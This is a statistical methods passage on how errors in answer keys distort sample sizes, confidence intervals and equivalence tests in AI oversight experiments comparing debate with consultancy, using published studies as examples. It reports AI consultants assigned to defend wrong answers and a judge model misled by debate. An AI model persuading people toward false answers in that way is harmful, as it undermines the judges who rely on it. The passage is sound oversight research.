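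A simulation in *BigO(Bench)* isolates the part of this mistake that concerns the key. Models in this benchmark had to name the class of a program's running time or memory use. In each of 400 runs, the researchers corrupted 15% of the labels. They measured how much the difference between two models' scores varied across runs, averaged over all 45 pairs of models. They did this both with one faulty key shared by all the models and with separate errors for each model. They tried three kinds of corruption, changing labels to a random class, the next slower class or the next faster one.

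| Labels and kind of corruption | Shared key, standard deviation | Separate errors, standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, random | 0.57 points | 1.52 points | 2.6 |
| Time, one class slower | 0.48 | 1.42 | 3.0 |
| Time, one class faster | 0.57 | 1.46 | 2.6 |
| Memory, random | 0.70 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| Memory, one class slower | 0.62 | 1.33 | 2.1 |
| Memory, one class faster | 0.74 | 1.36 | 1.8 |

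The ratio in the last column depends on how often the two models differ and on the number of possible answers, so it doesn't carry over to oversight tests with two options. In those tests, a shared key error matters only on questions where the two verdicts differ, and it changes the difference between the scores by two. Separate errors change it by one each, on any question. Working through the variances gives a ratio of 1/√(2ψ), where ψ is the share of questions on which the verdicts differ. The ratio is 1.4 when ψ is 25% and 2.2 when ψ is 10%.

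The simulation also held the questions fixed, so its ratios leave out the larger scatter from having a finite number of questions. The mistake is smaller when that scatter is included. At ψ = 25% and e = 10%, a study would need 410 questions if each protocol had its own key errors, compared with 299 with a shared key.

The same experiments also test the formula for questions with several options. There were five classes, and the models' original accuracies ranged from 37.4% to 47.7%. Corrupting 15.1% of the memory labels at random lowered their scores by 8.9% to 11.2% of the original values. If a wrong key is equally likely to mark any false option, the formula predicts falls of 8.8% to 11.0%.

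### Two checks from medicine

Medical researchers have tested more directly how misclassified outcomes affect sample size. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* (Lee, Kross and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial with 2,512 hospital patients. The doctors of half the patients received a prompt to talk with them about the goals of their care. The outcome was whether the medical record documented such a conversation within 30 days. Reading all the records by hand would have taken an estimated 3,000 hours, so the team trained a language model to do it.

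If no outcomes were misclassified, the trial would have 80% power to detect a difference of 5.4 points. But the model correctly classified only 82.5% of the patients who had had such a conversation and 89.2% of those who hadn't. The attenuation factor is therefore 0.825 + 0.892 − 1 = 0.717, and dividing 5.4 by 0.717 gives a detectable difference of 7.5 points. Lee and colleagues' full calculation, which also accounts for the change in variance, gives 7.6 points. They also simulated 10,000 trials with misclassified outcomes for each of many combinations of error rates and true differences, and the simulated power closely matched the calculated power.

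The simulations did not use the formula, so their agreement with it is a good test of the algebra. Errors added little variance in that trial because about a third of the patients in the control group had a documented conversation, and a rate that close to 50% already has nearly the maximum variance. In oversight experiments with accuracies of 84% or more, errors reduce power both by shrinking the measured difference and by increasing the variance.

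Lee and colleagues finally had people check the passages that the model flagged, which took 34 hours of reading. Their checks raised the factor to about 0.93 and lowered the smallest detectable difference to 5.7 points.

The second check allows for errors that are not random. Gibson, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Designing image segmentation studies*, compare computer programs that outline an organ in a medical scan. Each program labels every voxel, a small block of the image, as inside or outside the organ, and the researchers score the labels against a reference outline that somebody drew by hand. Each voxel is in effect a two-option question, and the reference outline is the key. If A and B are the two programs' labels, L those of a cheap reference and H those of a better one, all coded as 1 or 0, their formula says that switching from H to L changes the measured difference by

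2(p(a) − p(b))(p(l) − p(h)) + 2cov(A − B, L − H),

where each p is the share of voxels that the source labels as inside, and cov is the covariance. The first term covers a reference that draws the organ too large and so favours the program that does the same. The second covers any other tendency of the reference's errors to coincide with one program's labels. Together they equal −2(E_b − E_w), the correction for wrong keys on discordant questions.

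Gibson and colleagues tested this formula on 30 prostate scans from a public competition. One experienced clinical reader drew the better reference outlines and another verified them, while a graduate student without clinical training drew the lower-quality ones. For each of the 45 possible pairs of ten programs, the researchers used the formula to predict the power of a study that relied on the student's outlines, then simulated 100,000 studies to check the prediction. The median absolute error was 6 percentage points. For two pairs, the formula overestimated the power by 27 and 29 points. Those pairs had the smallest differences, 0.1 and 0.2 points, and a slight error in estimating the covariance can outweigh a difference that small. Researchers who expect a small gap between protocols can't rely on this kind of correction without a very precise estimate of the errors in the key.

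### Extra judges on the same questions

A team that has run out of questions may ask more judges to answer the ones it has. Like repeating the whole experiment, this averages out random variation in the verdicts but doesn't change the key's errors, and so doesn't change λ. It also doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Debate helps more on some questions than on others, and a small study may happen to include too many that favour one protocol.

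Suppose that debate raises the chance of a right verdict by 10 points on average, and that this advantage varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a variance of 0.04. With one judge per question and protocol and ψ = 25%, the total variance under a perfect key is 0.24. The other 0.20 comes from random variation in the judges' verdicts. Averaging over m judges per question and protocol divides only that 0.20 by m.

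| Judges per question under each protocol | Questions needed, perfect key | Questions needed, 10% key errors | Judging sessions, 10% key errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | 299 | 598 |
| 2 | 110 | 177 | 708 |
| 5 | 63 | 103 | 1,030 |
| Unlimited | 32 | 54 | no limit |

Using more judges per question considerably reduces the number of questions needed in this example, although the smallest numbers are rough because the formula assumes a large sample. The faulty key still raises the number needed, by about 60% with one judge per question and about 70% with an unlimited number. Adding judges also takes more sessions than adding questions, because a second judge on an old question is affected by the same peculiarities of that question, including any wrong answer in the key.

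When judges answer consistently, asking them the same questions again adds almost no precision. *BigO(Bench)* had each model answer every question 20 times. For predictions of running time, the choice of the 311 problems contributed a standard deviation of 1.89 points to a model's score, label errors at a 15% rate contributed 1.10, and the limited number of attempts contributed 0.14. Even unlimited attempts would have removed only the last of these.

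### Judges and stories that recur

The formulas treat each question as independent evidence, but one judge decides many questions and one story supplies several. If debate works especially well for some judges or stories, results from the same judge or story resemble each other, and the study provides less information than the same number of independent sessions would.

Statisticians allow for clustered results with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. Here m is the number of results per cluster, such as the questions about one story, and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of results by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 250 questions, ten per story and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.45 and the effective sample size is about 172 independent questions.

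Even a small correlation within clusters can greatly increase the number of questions needed if the clusters are large. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro by their 14 subjects, about 859 questions each, and calculated the ICC of the difference between models adjacent in the ranking. For one pair the ICC was only 0.036, but the design effect was 31.5. The number of questions needed to tell the two models apart rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contains. For a typical pair the design effect was 1.9. Estimates from 14 clusters are uncertain, and the result also depends on the choice of clusters. When Kotawala grouped the questions at random, the effect disappeared, as expected.

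When comparing protocols, the relevant variation between clusters is in the gap between protocols, not in overall accuracy. A skilled judge who decides equal numbers of debates and consultancies raises both scores, so most of the effect of that skill cancels in the difference. Less of it cancelled in the New York study because the pool of participants changed during the study. If the adjustment for differences between judges affected only the standard error, the rise in the p-value from 0.04 to 0.0487 corresponds to a design effect of about 1.09, equivalent to losing about 20 of the 250 sessions.

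The loss could be larger when the results are meant to apply to new judges. With 19 participants, a few unusual people can influence the gap, and two of the 19 matched the key in all 36 debates they judged. Asking the same 19 people another hundred questions would not show how typical they are. The problem is more severe when a study uses one language model as its judge, because however many questions it runs, its standard error covers the choice of questions but not how the gap might change with another model.

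## What a finding of no difference shows

When a study finds no significant difference between two protocols, they may be equally accurate, or one may be better by too little for a developer to care about. The study may also have had too few questions to detect a large difference, or errors in the answer key may have shrunk a difference that it would otherwise have detected. The p-value doesn't distinguish these cases, but a confidence interval distinguishes most of them if researchers adjust it for errors in the key and decide how large a difference would matter.

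### Rescaling the interval

If key errors are random, the measured gap estimates λΔ, so dividing both ends of its interval by λ gives an interval for the true gap. Suppose a random 10% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong, so λ = 0.8. Suppose also that a developer has decided that a true gap below 5 points in either direction would not affect its choice of protocol, so the equivalence margin is ±5 points. The table shows how to interpret four possible results.

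| Measured interval | Interval for the true gap | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to +3 | −3.75 to +3.75 | Any gap is too small to matter, and it may be zero |
| +1 to +3.5 | +1.25 to +4.4 | One protocol is better, by too little to matter |
| −4.5 to +4.5 | −5.6 to +5.6 | The same result with a perfect key would have ruled out a gap that matters |
| −12 to +10 | −15 to +12.5 | The study has too few questions, even if its key is perfect |

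No interval can show that a gap is exactly zero, because it always contains other values close to zero.

Rescaling with a known λ doesn't change the significance test. The gap and its standard error both grow by the factor 1/λ, so their ratio and the p-value stay the same, and an interval that contained zero still contains it. But the interval also widens by 1/λ, so larger true gaps remain plausible.

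In practice λ is an estimate, and its uncertainty widens the interval. If D is the measured gap, s its standard error and t the standard error of λ, the standard error of the corrected gap is approximately

√(s² + (D/λ)²t²) / λ.

The extra term shrinks with the measured gap D, so it hardly matters when D is near zero. Suppose an audit of 200 questions finds 15 random errors, which gives λ = 0.85 with a standard error of about 0.037. For a measured gap of 10 points with a standard error of 2, including the extra term raises the corrected standard error from 2.35 to 2.41 points. For a gap of 2 points with a standard error of 6, the corrected standard error does not change noticeably.

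Uncertainty about the kind of fault matters more. For the New York reading questions, λ could be anywhere from 0.74, if every doubtful question had a swapped key, to 1, if the judges could always guess what the question's writer intended. When the measured interval contains zero, the cautious choice is the smallest plausible λ, because it gives the widest corrected interval.

If the errors are not random, dividing by λ is wrong, but the true gap can still be bounded. When a share e of a two-option key is wrong, each protocol's measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by at most e, so the measured gap can be off by at most 2e in either direction. If 3% of the key is wrong, widening the interval by 6 points at each end allows for any pattern of errors.

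### The AI debaters in New York

Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 played the experts. Judges chose the marked answer in 68 of 87 debates (78%) and 61 of 76 consultancies (80%). The difference, debate minus consultancy, is −2.1 points, with a standard error of 6.4 points and a 95% interval from −14.6 to +10.4 points.

Dividing the interval by 0.85, the estimate of λ for these questions, gives −17 to +12. That interval includes a 10-point advantage for debate, about the size of the advantage measured with human experts, and a similar advantage for consultancy. With λ = 0.74, it would run from −20 to +14. Errors in the answer key widen the interval, but the number of sessions matters more. Even with a perfect key, the team would have needed about six times as many sessions to narrow the interval to 5 points on either side of the estimate.

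Errors in the answer key also limited how large an advantage for debate the study could measure. If a perfect judge would match only 92.5% of the key, debate could lead consultancy's 80% by at most 12.5 measured points. So even if AI debates had led judges to the truth every time, a study of this size would have detected the difference only about 64% of the time. The chance of detection would have been higher if judges could guess the intended answer on faulty questions.

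Random key errors at these rates do not reverse the expected order, so they cannot explain why debate scored lower. Chance could easily reverse it, and the AI debaters also argued poorly. They quoted 127 new characters per round out of a possible 500, compared with 362 for human debaters, and 35% of their quotation repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for the humans. The AI consultants were bad at deception. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the answer marked correct.

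Michael and colleagues suggest that more skilled experts make debate better and consultancy worse. Their data are weak evidence for this. Debate led consultancy by 10.5 points with human experts and trailed it by 2.1 points with AI experts. The first gap is statistically significant and the second is not, but that does not establish that the two gaps differ. The difference between them is 12.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +29 and a p-value of about 0.13.

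### Why the power implied by the result adds nothing

Researchers sometimes defend a null result by calculating the power their study would have had if the true gap equalled the measured one. This calculation adds no information beyond the p-value, because both depend only on z, the measured gap divided by its standard error. The calculated power is about 50% when p is 0.05 and falls as p rises, so every insignificant result looks underpowered by this measure, however many questions the study had. For the AI debaters, z is −0.33, p is about 0.74 and the calculated power is 6%.

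The measure also cannot detect a poor key, because correcting for λ multiplies the gap and its standard error by the same factor, leaving z and the calculated power unchanged. A useful power calculation starts with a true gap large enough to matter, chosen without looking at the result, and multiplies it by λ.

Elasky and colleagues took a better approach to the two model pairings in which they found no significant gain from debate. They calculated the smallest gain they would have had an 80% chance of detecting, which was 3.3 points for one pairing and 4.6 for the other. They concluded that debate gave no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points, without claiming that the gain was zero. The intervals around the measured gains, +1.4 points (−0.9 to +3.7) and −0.2 points (−3.4 to +3.1), support a similar conclusion more directly. The minimum detectable difference doesn't take the measured gain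 into account, so a true gain slightly larger than 3.3 points is still compatible with the first result.

### Testing for equivalence

To claim that two protocols perform alike, researchers need a test that can reject the opposite claim. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the margin. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin, and conclude that the protocols are equivalent if both tests reject. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

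The margin is for gaps in true accuracy, so researchers must shrink it before applying it to measured gaps. If a developer cares about true gaps of 5 points or more, and 7.5% of the answers in a two-option key are wrong at random, the margin for the measured gap is ±4.25 points. Leaving it at ±5 would allow true gaps of up to 5.9 points.

Errors in the answer key make it easier to claim that two protocols are equivalent. In the next table, we assume that both protocols judge the same questions and that their verdicts differ on 25% of them. The third column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true gap is zero. The last column gives the chance that a study of that size wrongly declares equivalence, using the unadjusted margin, when the true gap is exactly 5 points. The test should limit this chance to 5%.

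| Key error rate | Correct margin for the measured gap | Questions needed | False equivalence with a ±5 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ±5.0 points | 857 | 5% |
| 5% | ±4.5 | 1,058 | 9% |
| 7.5% | ±4.25 | 1,186 | 13% |
| 10% | ±4.0 | 1,339 | 18% |
| 20% | ±3.0 | 2,379 | 62% |

At a key error rate of 7.5%, a true gap of 5 points produces an average measured gap of 4.25, which lies inside the unadjusted margin. As the number of questions grows, the equivalence test therefore becomes almost certain to declare two protocols equivalent when they are not. By contrast, random key errors never produce extra false alarms in an ordinary significance test.

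For the AI debaters, the 90% interval runs from about −15 to +10 points after rescaling, so the result shows equivalence only if a 15-point gap is small enough to ignore. The upper end is 9.8, so a one-sided test narrowly rules out a 10-point advantage for debate, but the two-sided 95% interval does not. If λ is 0.80 instead of 0.85, the one-sided test no longer rules it out either.

Carro and colleagues infer from a null result that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. They asked some judges about the statement the debate had covered and others about a related statement on the same topic. Final accuracy was 57.6% in the first group and 58.4% in the second, a difference of −0.8 points with an interval of −15.0 to +13.3. But this interval allows accuracy to be 13 points higher on the debated statement than on the related one. Accuracy in the first group improved by 16 points,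 so most of that improvement might not carry over. Errors in the key would widen the interval further.

When two protocols give verdicts on the same questions, researchers can sometimes put an upper bound on the true accuracy gap without an answer key, because the gap can't be larger than the share of questions on which the verdicts differ. Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with a shorter version in which the judge saw only the critic's opening position. In the three pairings where debate helped, the two versions gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks, so the rebuttals changed the judge's accuracy by at most 1 to 6 percentage points, depending on the pairing. That holds even if every test used to score the verdicts was faulty.

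### Whether key errors could explain the published nulls

Random errors in the answer key shrink every measured gap on the same questions by the same factor. If a study uses the same key throughout and detects a benefit from one kind of help but not from another, errors in the key are a poor explanation for the difference. The early experiments on reading questions include such a comparison.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each writer also selected short excerpts from the passage. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the passage. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the passage, the excerpts and the arguments. Three workers judged each question.

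The excerpts raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on how the researchers chose the wrong option. Adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. The released data cover 1,472 questions. If each question had three judgments per condition, the overall loss of 2 to 3 points is uncertain by about 2 points either way. The questions and key were good enough to show that excerpts help. Dividing the loss from adding arguments by λ would make it larger, not turn it into a gain.

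Errors concentrated on particular questions could reverse the order, but only if there were many of them. Turning a true gain of 5 points into a measured loss of 2.5 would require wrong keys on at least 3.75% of all questions, all of them questions where only the judges who saw the arguments found the truth. The setting is a more likely explanation. Each writer argued without seeing the other's argument, and about a quarter of the workers who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

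The same group then added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. When abstaining paid little, judges who saw only the passage and excerpts were right on 81% of the questions they answered, compared with 78% for judges who also saw the arguments and rebuttals. When abstaining paid more, both groups reached 83%. None of the differences was significant.

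There is evidence that this study's key was poor. When the researchers reviewed a sample of the arguments, several noted that readers might reasonably disagree about the more interpretive questions, such as those about a story's mood. Such questions add little to any measured gap. If a third of the questions had been unsettled and the rest had correct keys, λ would have been about 0.67, and a true 5-point gain from debate would have measured 3.3 points on average. With 16 judges, chance could easily hide a gain that small. But the measured differences were zero or negative, so a poor key could not have hidden the gain unless chance had also lowered the result.

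Later teams hid the passage from the judge, which gave the experts more to contribute. According to Kenton and colleagues, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy on QuALITY with language models as experts. Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, and debate again beat consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to defend an assigned answer. Their mixed results came from comparing debate with unassisted judging on tasks without a hidden article.

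Some of these mixed results could be due to the number of questions, which was 128 per task. If the two protocols gave different verdicts on a quarter of them, the gap would have to be about 12 points for a single task to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even with a perfect key. Pooling the five text tasks without an article would lower this to about 5.5 points. Kenton and colleagues made two-option questions by pairing the marked answer with a random alternative. With this pairing, λ is around 0.9 at the fault rates that auditors found in MMLU and in the best-checked part of GPQA, so errors in those keys would shrink a true gain only slightly. One of the tasks, PrOntoQA, consists of synthetic logic problems whose answers follow from how the problems are built, so errors in the key would explain little of a null result there.

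Another finding relies on a comparison that is more sensitive to key errors. In open consultancy, the judge was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. The researchers must use the key to decide which choices were wrong. Suppose the consultant is right 90% of the time and a random 5% of the key is wrong. The consultant then disagrees with the key on 14% of questions, and the key is wrong on about a third of those. If judges accept right choices 90% of the time and wrong ones 70%, the measured difference is 13.5 points instead of 20. The true difference is multiplied by 0.67, although 1 − 2e is 0.9. An accurate consultant makes few mistakes, so errors in the key make up a large part of its apparent mistakes. These errors would still only shrink a true difference, not erase it.

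The choice of baseline can also produce a null. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with three forms of consultancy on two groups of questions:

| Protocol | Judge accuracy, easy questions | Judge accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
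| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both the easy and the hard questions. Its lead over double consultancy was 0.3 points on the easy questions and 3.7 on the hard ones. Random errors in the answer key would shrink the 9-point and 0.3-point leads by the same factor, so they cannot explain why one is so much smaller. Chance or the extra information from a second consultant might explain it.

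The paper argues that if debate had helped only on easy questions, this would have suggested that it works only on simpler problems, at least with current models. Errors in the answer key could create that impression, because they are probably more common on hard questions. If λ were 0.95 for easy questions and 0.85 for hard ones, debate's measured lead over a single consultant, 9 points in both groups, would correspond to true leads of 9.5 points on easy questions and 10.6 on hard ones.

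### Machine-checked tasks and reversals

Elasky and colleagues' code and logic experiments provide the clearest findings of no difference that errors in the answer key cannot explain. They report macro-F1, a score that rewards judges for recognizing both right and wrong solutions, because a judge that approved nearly everything could have high accuracy. If right and wrong solutions are equally common and the judge recognizes both equally well, macro-F1 equals accuracy, and errors in the key shrink differences in both by the same factor. Otherwise, the factor is only approximate for macro-F1.

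Debate raised the score on 976 programming problems by 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) when a large Qwen model argued and a smaller one judged. On the same problems and tests, it changed the score by only +1.4 points with a pair of gpt-oss models and by −0.2 with two smaller Qwen models. For label errors to shrink a true 14-point gain to 3.7 points, the top of the gpt-oss interval, λ would have to be about 0.26, which means random errors in 37% of the labels. An error rate that high is implausible because extra work had gone into improving the tests.

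In another experiment, the researchers kept the solutions and speeches from the large Qwen pairing and replaced only the judge, with a model as strong as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8). The stronger judge scored 11 points higher after a consultancy and about the same after a debate. The same tests scored the solutions, so the lead shrank because the judge was stronger. A finding of no difference with a strong judge can therefore be correct, because the judge no longer needs the critic.

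Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when both the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was no better than the judge. The gpt-oss judge also checked less often under debate, where 16–31% of its correct verdicts showed independent verification, compared with 67–82% under consultancy. The explanation rests on five pairings, and the researchers treat it as a hypothesis.

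Some protocols make judges significantly worse, and random errors in the answer key cannot cause that. In the smaller Qwen pairing, adding a second consultant lowered the score by 5.6 points (2.2 to 9.2). Carro and colleagues found that the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, fell from 72.3% before a debate to 47.5% after it. Random errors would have made both losses look smaller than they were.

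No domain expert had verified the same study's answer key, but one of its results suggests the key has few errors. After a debate, Gemini 3 Flash chose the statement marked true 96% of the time. Random errors in the key cap a judge's expected score at 1 − e, so the error rate e is probably about 4% or less, or up to about 8% allowing for chance. λ is then at least 0.84, unless the model shares the researchers' mistakes. Errors in the key therefore probably explain little of the mixed results with AI judges.

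Some of those findings of no difference average opposite effects. Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, to begin with either a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. Its overall accuracy barely changed after a debate, from 52.3% to 50.8%, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the correct belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the mistaken one. Consultancy did the reverse, lowering the first group's accuracy from 92% to 75% and raising the second's from 11% to 21%. Overall accuracy after the two protocols was still within 3 points.

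The human results from the same study are less decisive than its summary suggests. Accuracy improved significantly after debate and did not improve after consultancy. Final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, a difference of 8.9 points with an interval from −6 to +24. But the debate group started 10 points lower. The difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy is 18.8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 36 before any correction for multiple comparisons. Carro and colleagues also compare their study with a 2025 study by Salman Rahman and colleagues on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges in that study gained less from debate but started from a higher accuracy, which leaves less room for improvement, as with the stronger Qwen judge.

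The next table lists the main comparisons. The intervals are calculated from the published figures, except those from Elasky and colleagues, who calculated their own.

| Study | Comparison | Size | Gap in points | 95% interval | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn, 2022 | Arguments and excerpts against excerpts alone | 1,472 questions | −2 to −3 | about −5 to 0 | Question writers |
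| Parrish and colleagues, two turns, 2022 | The same, with rebuttals | 16 judges | −3 or 0, depending on the reward for abstaining | not significant | Question writers |
| Michael and colleagues, human experts, 2023 | Debate against consultancy | 154 and 96 sessions | +10.5 | 0 to +21 | Question writers, strict filter |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 experts, 2023 | Debate against consultancy | 87 and 76 sessions | −2.1 | −14.6 to +10.4 | Question writers, strict filter |
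| Kenton and colleagues, tasks without an article, 2024 | Debate against unassisted judging | 128 questions per task | small or none | about 9 either way per task, if verdicts differ on 25% | Existing test sets |
| Elasky and colleagues, gpt-oss, 2026 | Debate against open consultancy | up to 976 problems | +1.4 (macro-F1) | −0.9 to +3.7 | Programmed tests |
| Elasky and colleagues, smaller Qwen models, 2026 | Debate against open consultancy | up to 976 problems | −0.2 (macro-F1) | −3.4 to +3.1 | Programmed tests |
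| Carro and colleagues, human judges, 2026 | Debate against consultancy | 92 and 80 judges | +8.9 | −6 to +24 | Researchers, no expert check |

### Why a significant gap may still be too large

Random key errors make the average measured gap across all studies smaller than the true gap, but the average across only the significant studies can be larger. A small study reaches significance only if its measured gap is large, and when the true gap is modest, a large measured gap usually means that chance has pushed it upwards.

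The next table shows the size of this effect when the two protocols are tested on separate questions, their true accuracies are 84% and 74%, and the answer key has random errors on 7.5% of questions. The true gap is 10 points, and the average measured gap is 8.5. The last column shows the average measured gap among studies that find a significant advantage for the better protocol.

| Sessions per protocol | Chance of a significant result | Average significant gap |
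|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16% | 21.6 points |
| 100 | 28% | 15.8 |
| 250 | 59% | 11.0 |
| 500 | 87% | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 8.5 |

In this example, the average statistically significant gap is larger than the true gap of 10 points in studies with fewer than about 350 sessions per protocol. Correcting for errors in the key makes the exaggeration worse in these studies. Dividing 15.8 by 0.85 gives 18.6 points, almost twice the true gap. The correction brings the average significant gap closer to 10 only in studies with more than about 500 sessions per protocol. With 1,000 sessions per protocol, it raises the average from 8.5 to 10.

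Studies miss smaller true gaps more often and exaggerate them more when they do find them. If debate's true advantage were 5 points, only about 11% of studies with the same numbers of sessions as the New York study would find a significant advantage for debate. Those studies would report an average advantage of about 14 points, nearly three times the true figure, because a measured gap would have to be at least about 11 points to be significant.

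The human result from New York, a gap of 10.5 points, was about the smallest that could have been significant with 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Correcting for errors in the answer key raises it to 12 points, but if readers had noticed the result only because it was significant, a typical true gap behind it could well be smaller than 10. Michael and colleagues reduced this selection effect by publishing the null result for AI experts in the same paper. A reader who collects only the significant comparisons from many such papers reintroduces it.

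## Spending a budget on more questions, better keys or checks of disagreements

A team with a faulty answer key can run more questions, pay more people to check each answer, or check only the answers that affect the comparison. The cheapest choice depends mostly on how much a debate or consultancy costs compared with checking one answer.

### One label each for more questions

The makers of many test sets ask several people to label each item and use the majority vote as the key. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, a team is most likely to identify the better of two classifiers if it instead collects one label per item and covers more items. In their set-up, the team can afford k labels, each of which is right with probability q, where q is above one half. It collects m labels on each of k/m items, where m is odd, and picks the classifier that matches the majority vote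 on more items.

Labeling more questions helps more than taking a majority vote on each one. If each label has accuracy q, a majority vote of three has accuracy M = 3q² − 2q³. The vote raises the attenuation factor λ from 2q − 1 to 2M − 1, an increase by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. With 90% accurate labels, λ rises only from 0.80 to 0.944, a factor of 1.18. Spreading the same labels over three times as many questions cuts the standard error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

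Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, a result about rare events, to find how fast the chance of picking the wrong classifier falls as the test grows. Each question multiplies an upper bound on that chance by z + 2√(xy), where x is the chance that only the better classifier matches the key, y the chance that only the worse one does, and z the chance that their answers agree. If the classifiers' true accuracies are 84% and 74%, their verdicts differ on 25% of questions, and labels are 90% accurate, three questions with one label each multiply the bound by 0.961. One question keyed by the majority vote of three labels multiplies it by 0.981, so majority voting needs about 2.1 times as many labels to reach the same bound.

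The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for all budgets. To check, they calculated the exact chance of success for almost five billion combinations of test size, number of labels and accuracies. One label per item was at least as good in every combination that met their assumptions, except for differences of about one part in a trillion, which they attribute to rounding.

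They recommend considering several labels per item when a team wants a precise estimate of one classifier's accuracy, when the labels are biased against the better classifier, or when unlabelled items are expensive.

Labels in oversight research may be biased, because debate may expose mistakes that ordinary readers make. In the earlier example, the key was 70% accurate on questions that only debate got right and 95% accurate on those that only consultancy got right, which shrank a 10-point gap to 0.25 points. If each label has those accuracies independently, taking the majority of three labels raises the measured gap to about 2.5 points, and the majority of five raises it to 4.3. Voting helps here only because each person is right more than half the time on the questions that only debate got right. If most readers make the writer's mistake, a majority vote makes the key worse.

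### When every question needs its own debate

Dorner and Hardt's main result assumes that labeling is the only cost of adding an item. In an oversight experiment, each extra question also needs its own debate or consultancy. In Michael and colleagues' New York experiment, two people had to read a whole story before debating a question about it. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies 4.0, and Michael and colleagues put the average session at about 1,000 words. A validator, someone who checks an answer independently, only has to read the story and answer the question.

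Let S be the cost of putting one question through both protocols and L the cost of one validator's label. With shared questions and a small gap, λ²Δ² is negligible beside the discordant share ψ, so the number needed is proportional to 1/λ². With m validators per question, λ is 2M − 1 and each question costs S + mL. The cheapest m is therefore the one that minimises

(S + mL) / (2M − 1)².

For validators who are 90% accurate, this is (S + L)/0.64 with one validator and (S + 3L)/0.891 with three. Three validators are therefore better than one if the sessions for a question cost more than about 4.1 times as much as a label. The next table gives the thresholds for other accuracies.

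| Accuracy of each validator | Three beat one when S exceeds | Five beat three when S exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.0 labels | 77 labels |
| 90% | 4.1 | 21 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The table below applies the rule to a 10-point gap, verdicts that differ on 25% of questions, and validators who are 90% accurate. Costs are expressed as multiples of the cost of one label.

| Validators per question | Key accuracy | Questions needed | Total cost, S = 2 | Total cost, S = 10 | Total cost, S = 40 |
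|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 299 | 897 | 3,289 | 12,259 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 213 | 1,065 | 2,769 | 9,159 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 196 | 1,372 | 2,940 | 8,820 |

Human experiments like the New York one probably lie above the threshold of four. Putting one question through both protocols takes two judges, plus three experts' time to read the story and write, though experts and validators can both spread the reading of a story over several questions. Experiments with AI experts and AI judges may lie far below the threshold, because the sessions are cheap and having a specialist check a graduate-level science question is expensive. It is then better to label more questions once each, as long as more are available. A team that has already used all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond can only improve the key.

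The threshold also depends on the design. If a benchmark already supplies one 90% accurate label for free, adding two validators is worth the money when S exceeds the cost of about 5.1 labels. If each protocol has its own questions, key errors also add variance and S becomes the cost of a single session. In the example of 84% against 74%, the threshold then falls to about 2.5 labels.

The rule assumes that validators err independently. Suppose each validator mislabels 10% of questions, including 5% of all questions on which every validator makes the same mistake. A majority vote of three is then 94.2% accurate instead of 97.2%, and the threshold rises from about four labels to about eight.

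The New York questions suggest that shared mistakes are common. Michael and colleagues report that untimed annotators matched the key on 89% of the hard questions in QuALITY. The team kept only questions whose three or five untimed annotators had all chosen the marked answer. If those annotators had erred independently, at most about one wrong key entry in 750 would have passed a check by three of them. Yet the debaters rated 3% of the marked answers as wrong and 10% as arguable. Some of these ratings may be mistaken, but the difference is too large for independent errors to explain well.

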